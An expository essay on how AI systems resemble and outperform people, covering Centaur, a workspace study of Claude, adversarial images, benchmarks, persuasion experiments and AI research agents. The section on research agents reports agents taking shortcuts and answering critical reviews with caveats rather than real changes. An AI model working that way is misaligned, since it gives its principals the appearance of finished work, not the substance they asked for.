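Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a model's fit to human behaviour doesn't show that it uses human processes. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so its agreement with them is expected, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices. Similarly, Turing's digital computer could imitate another machine's errors without working the same way.

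They also tried to show this by experiment. They gave five ordinary language models information about the two-step task and its rewards, without training them on human choices, and scored how well they predicted 300 human decisions. The table converts the published scores into the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's actual choice.

| Model | Typical probability of the person's choice |
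|---|---|
| Centaur | 60% |
| Five ordinary language models with task information | 56–58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, before it became Centaur | 53% |
| Two of the ordinary models without the current round's reward | 50–51% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The ordinary models' figures almost match Centaur's, but Da Pelo and colleagues warn against comparing them strictly, because they estimated the ordinary models' probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times and took Centaur's directly from the model. Their control test is a stronger reason for caution. When the two models they checked weren't given the information about the reward in the current round, they did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fit human choices fairly well because of what it has been told about the task, and such a fit is little evidence of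 how people choose. It doesn't show that any good language model could replace Centaur.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compare Centaur with standard theories of how people play the game. In these theories, people adjust their expectations a little after each reward, work out where a rocket is likely to take them, keep track of what has happened, and can hold only three or four items in mind. Of these four features, the researchers credit Centaur only with keeping track of what has happened. Its weights stay fixed during the game, and it can consult the entire record of play at once.

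The unlimited memory is a clear internal difference from people. The claim that Centaur doesn't work out where the rockets lead is weaker, because it is inferred from Centaur's general design and not from a search for such a calculation inside it. Nobody could have predicted from Claude's design that it would plan rhymes in advance.

The brain scans don't settle whether language models think like people. A model's internal activity might track a person's brain activity just because both respond to the same events in the same game. Da Pelo and colleagues had ordinary language models write out made-up brain activity to see whether it would correlate with real scans. However, their instructions included an example of real-looking values for 14 brain regions, which the models could have imitated. This shows that a correlation can be easy to produce, but Centaur passed a different test.

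### A workspace inside Claude

Recent evidence that language models resemble people internally comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) compared Claude with global workspace theory, an influential theory of the human brain that not all neuroscientists accept. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our being aware of them. A few results at a time enter a shared workspace, where other processes can use them, and only these results are available for us to talk about and reason with.

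The researchers looked for internal patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to avoid picking up quirks of a single prompt. They could then list the words that Claude was disposed to say at each point, even if it never said them. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. Its internal patterns included "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

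Anthropic's researchers report that these patterns have five properties of the human workspace. Claude can report their contents, call them up on instruction, reason with them and use them for many different purposes, while most of its processing goes on outside them. For example, once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but did poorly at complex reasoning.

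This is better evidence than a resemblance between answers, because the researchers changed the patterns and saw what Claude could no longer do. It is also hard to dismiss as imitation of human text, because very little of what people write describes how the brain shares information between its parts.

The search was biased towards finding something familiar, though. Gurnee and colleagues started by looking for things that Claude could put into words, so the first of the five properties was there by design. Their main method also finds only concepts that match a single word or part of a word in Claude's vocabulary. If Claude reasons with concepts that people have no word for, this method would miss them.

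Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress. They say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Anthropic has also published results for open models, which should make the method easier for others to check.

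Claude's workspace resembles the brain's in what it does for the rest of the system, but much less in how the parts produce it, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the brain's architecture. In the brain, information enters the workspace and loops back to the processes that supplied it, while in Claude it passes through the layers once for each token. Claude also has no clearly separate processors for different kinds of input, and the researchers don't know whether it has anything like the sudden burst of activity that marks entry to the workspace in the brain.

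## Does making a system more human-like make it perform better?

Language models resemble people in some ways but not others. Developers can't infer from this whether making the models more human-like would improve them, and two well-known works give conflicting advice.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, 2016) argued that machines that learn and think like people need certain human ingredients. One is a causal model of the world, which represents what makes things happen and not just what tends to occur together. Others are an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts, and the ability to get better at learning with practice. The researchers expected these ingredients to help machines learn new tasks quickly.

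Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* for relying on computing power rather than built-in human knowledge. Building in that knowledge helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper.

Lake and colleagues predict that human-like ways of thinking will help most on new tasks with few examples, while Sutton predicts that any such advantage will shrink as computing power grows. Both could be right, and a machine might also learn these ways of thinking from data without anyone building them in. AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier programs without learning from human games, which fits Sutton's prediction, but it had a perfect simulator to practise in.

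To test either prediction, researchers have to make a system more human-like, keep everything else the same and see whether it does better. Comparing existing systems isn't enough, because a bigger network trained on more data may be both more accurate and less human-like without one causing the other.

### More accurate but less human-like

The best-studied case is image recognition. ImageNet, the standard test, contains more than a million photos in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is how often its first answer is the right category.

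In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of a photo people and 84 neural networks use to recognise an object. For people, they used a game in which one player uncovers the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object while a partner tries to name it. For the networks, they calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer. People concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

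The researchers then compared how people and networks ranked the pixels by importance. A score of 100 per cent would mean that a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The highest score was 38 per cent, and among networks more accurate than the one that achieved it, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network got 85.8 per cent of the photos right but scored only 22 per cent for agreement, the same as a network that got 63 per cent right.

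Some of the progress in accuracy may not be real. Fel and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains wrong labels and that networks may exploit shortcuts in it. For example, a network that recognises a fish by the angler's hands would label photos of caught fish correctly, but it couldn't use that cue for a fish in an aquarium.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found a similar pattern when they compared networks with monkeys' brains. Linsley and Serre also worked on the earlier study. They and Feng tested how well the activity inside a network predicts the activity of neurons in a part of the brain that helps monkeys recognise objects. The predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but they were worse for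 networks more accurate than that.

Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as a much weaker network from 2019.

These results describe older image classifiers, not current systems, but they show that networks can reach human accuracy while becoming less like us internally. Similarity in behavior may follow a different trend, since Linsley and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks' mistakes became more like people's as accuracy rose.

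### Teaching a network to look where people look

Fel and colleagues also trained four networks with penalties for wrong answers and for relying on different parts of a photo than people do. One network's agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy improved by 4 per cent. Two others also improved on both measures, while the fourth became much more human-like but hardly more accurate.

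This seems to contradict the comparison of the 84 networks, in which the most accurate ones were less human-like. But there may be ways to improve accuracy without abandoning human strategies. Developers had mostly used bigger networks and more data, which happened to move the networks away from those strategies.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the network did better because it was more human-like. The maps also showed the network roughly where the object was, which might help even if the maps came from a machine. A better test would compare people's maps with equally informative maps that mark the object but ignore what people find useful.

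Fel and colleagues couldn't test their method on the largest networks of the time, so we don't know whether those networks would benefit too. This matters because Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps at first, and results from four fairly small networks can't show whether it keeps helping as computing power grows.

### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot learning, in which a system learns a new category from a handful of examples, is a better test of what Lake and colleagues had in mind than ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy isn't a good test because networks train on so many examples.

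*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar two pictures are. A network is human-like here if it treats the same pictures as similar that people do. The researchers then gave the networks 1 to 80 examples of each new category.

They found a U-shaped relation. The most human-like networks learned best, but the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. Tests with unusual pictures showed the same pattern:

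| Test pictures | Five most human-like networks | Five in the middle | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that networks tend to get wrong | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U-shape from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or a chair?", and the student's own view of what is similar would give a different answer in a fraction ε of cases. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then:

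C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If a teacher and student always agree, each yes-or-no answer from the teacher gives the student one bit of information. If they disagree 10 per cent of the time, each answer gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs at least 1.9 times as many answers to learn the same amount. At 40 per cent disagreement, the student needs at least 34 times as many, and at 50 per cent the answers give no information. But at 90 per cent, each answer gives 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows the disagreement rate can reverse every answer.

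It isn't clear that the theory explains the results. In the theory, the low point is at 50 per cent disagreement, while in the statistical analysis it is at the average network, and these needn't be the same. Networks of the same design also tended to cluster. All the BEiT networks, for example, were very unlike people but good at few-shot learning, so part of the U-shape may come from a few successful designs.

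The effect is also weaker than it looks in the table, which compares extremes. After the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between a network's accuracy on the unusual pictures and its distance from average similarity were only about 0.15 to 0.24.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that being human-like is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The data support the claim that it isn't necessary, because some networks that were very unlike humans did well. Sufficiency is harder to establish by comparing trained networks. They also expect similarity to humans to help little with problems that people represent badly, such as protein folding. For protein folding, a system should match the laws of physics instead.

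Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, made networks more human-like on purpose. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in November 2025. It began with people choosing the odd one out of three pictures, and then had three steps:

1. The researchers adjusted a large image network, the "teacher", until it made the same choice as people 61.7 per cent of the time. People are only consistent enough to allow about 67 per cent, and guessing would give 33 per cent.
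2. The teacher judged ten million new sets of three photos.
3. The researchers trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements while keeping their weights close to the original ones.

Before this training, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. This should help it recognise other animals when its only example of an animal is a lizard.

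The researchers then tested the networks with one example per category, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the networks they tested also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on photos that tend to fool networks. They improved, too, when the new photos showed different kinds of object from those in training, such as other breeds of dog.

This is the best evidence here that making a system more human-like can improve it, but the human judgements may not explain all of the improvement. The networks also learned from the teacher, a large model trained on pictures with captions. One network's agreement with human choices rose from 35 to 47 per cent when it copied the teacher before the teacher had learned from human judgements, and to 60 per cent with the full method. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from copying the teacher rather than from the human judgements.

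The result also doesn't clearly favour Lake and colleagues over Sutton. Muttenthaler and colleagues taught the networks which things people find similar, not causal models or intuitive physics, and they used a general learning method and a lot of machine-made data. They warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

### Patterns that people can't see

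An adversarial image is one altered to make a network misclassify it, usually so slightly that people don't notice. Training calculates how to change the network's weights to reduce its error. An attacker uses the same kind of calculation to work out how to change each pixel to increase the error, without changing the weights. The network may then classify a photo as a cat even though it still looks like a dog to us.

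Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network fooled this way has often still learned something real about dogs. Photos contain patterns that are very useful for telling dogs from cats, but that people can't make sense of and that a tiny change can destroy. The attack works by changing these patterns.

Their experiment works like this:

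1. Alter a photo of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and label it "cat".
2. Do the same with the other training photos, choosing the new label at random each time.
3. Train a new network on these photos.
4. Test it on ordinary photos with the correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to people, and nobody could learn from them what a cat looks like. But the new network did well on ordinary photos, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about cats.

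Two papers dispute that this is a full explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit blind spots in a particular network rather than these patterns. Both explanations could be correct, for different images.

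A system that uses patterns people can't see gains accuracy but becomes easier to fool. Suppose a visible pattern gives the right answer for 90 per cent of ordinary photos and an invisible one for 95 per cent, but an attacker can make a network that relies on the invisible pattern wrong every time. If attackers can't affect the visible pattern, the invisible one still gives more right answers overall when fewer than about 5 per cent of the photos come from attackers. Relying on it may be fine for sorting holiday pictures but not for checking identities at a border.

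Even without an attacker, a pattern might fail because it depends on a particular camera and disappears when a hospital buys a new scanner. People also can't check a reason they can't see. But a pattern that doctors have overlooked would be valuable if it revealed a disease, and requiring human-like vision would exclude it. Linsley and colleagues similarly suggest that non-human strategies may be useful for analysing medical images.

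Some evidence suggests that resisting adversarial attacks and seeing like a person go together. In Linsley and colleagues' comparison, the network that best matched people in which parts of an image mattered most was one trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool. They also report that networks trained to rely on the same parts of an image as people responded more like people to such attacks. But the first result is only a correlation, and more accurate networks matched people less.

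### Predicting words better than readers do

With language, researchers can measure similarity by how long people take to read each word. People slow down at words they don't expect. From the probability that a language model gives a word, researchers calculate the word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. If a model predicts words as a reader does, its surprisal should be high where the reader slows down.

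In earlier studies of small language models, those that predicted text better also tended to match human reading times better. But when Oh and Schuler (2022) tested larger models in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, they found that within each model family, the larger models were better at predicting the text and worse at predicting how long people took to read it. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories and ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

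The larger models mainly underestimated how long people took to read nouns, adjectives and names. A model trained on a vast amount of text may predict a rare surname quite well, while most readers pause at it.

A second study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), examined how the match changed during training. It used eight models of different sizes that had processed the same text in the same order. Most matched human expectations best after about two billion tokens, then less closely as training continued to about 300 billion.

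This comparison comes closer to an intervention because it uses the same models at different stages of training. It suggests that extra training improved prediction and made the models less similar to humans. But the researchers varied training, not similarity, so they didn't test whether making a model more human-like would harm its performance.

There is also a simpler reason why effectiveness and outward similarity to people conflict here, as they do with arithmetic in Turing's imitation game. Any system that predicts the next word much better than people do will assign higher probabilities to words that surprise human readers, however it works inside. This conflict doesn't show that human methods are worse. The models are old, and the readers were all native English speakers, so the exact turning point may differ for other models and readers.

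### Does it matter how much text a model needs?

Sample efficiency is how well a system learns from a given amount of data, and people are far more sample-efficient than language models. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for training models on realistic amounts of language, allows up to 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. Estimates vary, and the table is meant only to show the scale. It assumes four tokens make three words.

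| Learner | Approximate words | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by about 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| Oh and Schuler's models when they best matched readers | 1.5 billion | 15 times |
| The same models after full training | 225 billion | 2,250 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 11 trillion | About 110,000 times |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and talks with people. A child's brain has also evolved to learn language, while a model starts with random weights. But Llama 3.1 would still have needed far more language than any person could read in a lifetime.

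Once somebody has paid for the training, this may not matter much. If training costs $100 million and the model answers ten billion questions, the training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. Developers can also copy a trained model, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school.

Learning from few examples matters much more when large datasets don't exist. A rare disease may have only a few hundred recorded cases, and a company's new product has no sales history. Cheaper computation doesn't supply the missing data. Lake and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because a system with a good causal model might work out what to do from a few cases.

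A general model doesn't have to learn such a task from nothing, though. It may already have learned a great deal about related diseases, and a user can include the few known cases in its prompt. A specialist who diagnoses a rare disease after seeing two patients also relies on decades of experience. We should compare how well the doctor and the model diagnose the disease given the same two cases, not how much training each needed beforehand.

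## Where do AI systems outperform people in practice, and where do they fall short?

By late 2026, researchers had compared AI systems with people on tasks very different from board games, including raising money for charity and writing research papers. The systems did extremely well on some and badly on others. Several results depend on how the tests treat memory, speed and mistakes.

Mathematics is one of the strongest cases. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard maths problems. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI claims 98 per cent for a new model in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

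OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of those 48 problems with their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that OpenAI couldn't see and 25 per cent of those it could, though the difference may be due to chance. The 98 per cent is OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults that affected scores on two of the original problems, and Epoch AI now treats that set as out of date, so the earlier and later scores may not be strictly comparable.

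GPT-6 Astra is still probably ahead of any one mathematician on FrontierMath, because few people could solve such hard problems in so many fields. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and the test doesn't measure that skill.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a set of turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another.

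The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A language model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the harness has to resend any information the model will need again. With ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over to the next request. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

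| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Keeping earlier reasoning affected Astra's score far more than increasing its reasoning effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

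The standard harness is better for comparing models because every company's model gets the same software, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. Under the standard conditions, a person would forget everything between moves except what was on a notepad, whereas ARC Prize's human players could rely on their memories. Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading, though. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent its predecessor scored using the standard harness.

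ARC Prize also counted how many actions each player needed. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI. The baseline comes from ordinary volunteers, so skilled players might do better.

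People were probably cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's run cost $17,332, which at that rate would have paid for nearly a thousand completed games, probably far more than the test contains.

Astra's notes don't look much like a person's. It invented a kind of algebra for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This worked well in games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says the real world is more complex and open-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

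### Persuading strangers

Persuasion has no fixed rules, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several groups of people. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. Software assigned them at random to a person or an AI model, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

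| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 human debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, and they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved, but by so little that it could have been chance.

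The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

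The AI won largely by doing more of something people also do. That still counts as outperforming them, since speed is part of effectiveness, but it isn't evidence that the AI argued better sentence for sentence.

The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in a separate experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

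Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The persuaders and participants were strangers who could communicate only by typing, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in person might do better than the AI.

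### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

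The agents surveyed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers with almost no technical help. Their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents tended to drop good ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

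Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who study AI professionally to predict what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on them. Most also expected, correctly, that the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach. The comparison was unequal because the authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had only six days. More time might not have helped much, though, since the agents finished early and left money unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

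METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar result in November 2026. Its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not so easily for a good research question.

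### More code, but not much more software

Being good at one part of a job may not improve the final product much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched programmers who started using AI tools with similarly active programmers from a year earlier.

With all the AI tools combined, programmers saved 180 per cent more batches of code changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more finished versions. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

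The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, where 0 would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human effort. In a simple version of their model, where code and human review count equally:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

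If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it to only 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a machine could write code far faster than any person and hardly speed up software delivery.

This is a study of programmers who chose when to start using AI, not of AI working alone. Code review could become less of a bottleneck if AI systems get good enough at it, or write code that needs less of it.

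### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt to measure a model's ability in human terms. METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need rather than how long the AI works.

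By this measure, progress has been fast, and METR (2026) describes a steady exponential increase. But the time horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

The curve has roughly this form, where H is the 50 per cent time horizon, t is the time a person needs and σ again turns any number into a percentage:

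success rate = σ(b × log₂(H ÷ t))

Claude's two time horizons give a b of about 0.41. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, Claude would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks that take a person under two minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a time horizon of almost five hours may not impress someone who needs an assistant to be right nearly every time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that the assumption behind this curve doesn't hold everywhere. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

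Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes add up. Yuan and colleagues' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI systems can use a computer for office work, mostly on tasks that involve several programs. The tasks take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous version. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete 30 steps without error 74 per cent of the time, but 250 steps only 8 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would complete 250 steps 78 per cent of the time. So a small gain in reliability can make a big difference on long tasks, and so can noticing and correcting mistakes.

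*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses OSWorld 2.0, reports that the benchmark's 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It scores agents both on whether they finish a task and on how much of it they get right. An employer may need to know whether the agent finishes, because somebody still has to complete an expense claim that is 90 per cent done. OpenAI says that Astra sets a new record for computer use, but a record among AI systems doesn't show that Astra outperforms an office worker.

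Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely with the type of work:

| Type of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
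|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate how long real tasks can be before AI's success rate falls below 80 per cent. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But on METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours at the same success rate in early 2026.

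Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. As he says, METR's figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Some of OpenAI's tasks were also vague or impossible, and Naam had to guess how much to allow for them. But the gap is still too large to assume that an AI with a time horizon of several hours can do any job of that length.

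### The cost of mistakes

An unreliable AI can still be worth using if it's cheap and somebody checks its work. Suppose an AI attempt costs $5, checking the result costs $15, and half the attempts succeed. A good result then takes two attempts on average and costs $40. A person who charges $120 per result and never makes a mistake is three times as expensive.

Now suppose the checks miss a tenth of the failures, and each missed failure costs $1,000. Out of 100 attempts, the checks accept 50 good results and 5 bad ones. The attempts and checks cost $2,000 and the bad results cost $5,000, for a total of $7,000. That is about $127 for each of the 55 accepted results, so the person is now slightly cheaper.

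The table shows the cost per accepted result for different checks, and for a better AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

| Share of failures that checks miss | AI succeeds 50% of the time | AI succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $25 |
| 1% | $50 | $27 |
| 5% | $86 | $37 |
| 10% | $127 | $49 |
| 30% | $262 | $93 |

The person becomes cheaper than the weaker AI once the checks miss more than about 9 per cent of failures. The better AI is cheaper than the person in every row. Real people make mistakes too. If 2 per cent of the person's results contained an unnoticed $1,000 mistake, the person would cost $140 per result, and the weaker AI would again be cheaper when the checks miss 10 per cent of failures.

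Unfamiliar errors matter because they affect how many failures the checks catch. An experienced editor knows where human writers tend to go wrong and looks there first. A language model can make a mistake in an unexpected place and present it in confident, well-organised prose. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have this problem. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

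Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also poor at detecting false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The participants weren't professional checkers, and the result applies to conversations in general, not just those with an AI. The researchers who reviewed the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues found the flaws easily, but they had spent months on the same questions, and checks of that quality cost much more than $15.

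AI mistakes that no human would make can be easy to catch. Some are so strange that anyone would notice them, and a program can check some kinds of work completely. In those cases, an AI that often makes such mistakes may still be the better choice.

### Do people and AI systems do better together?

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a team of both might do better than either alone. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81 per cent of the questions, both wrong on 1 per cent, and they disagree on the other 18 per cent.

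Making different errors helps a team only if it has some way to tell who is right when its members disagree. If two members are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right in 81 per cent of cases and disagree in 18 per cent. Settling the disagreements by tossing a coin makes the team right 81 + 9 = 90 per cent of the time, the same as either member alone. If they can tell who is right in three quarters of the disagreements, the team reaches 94.5 per cent.

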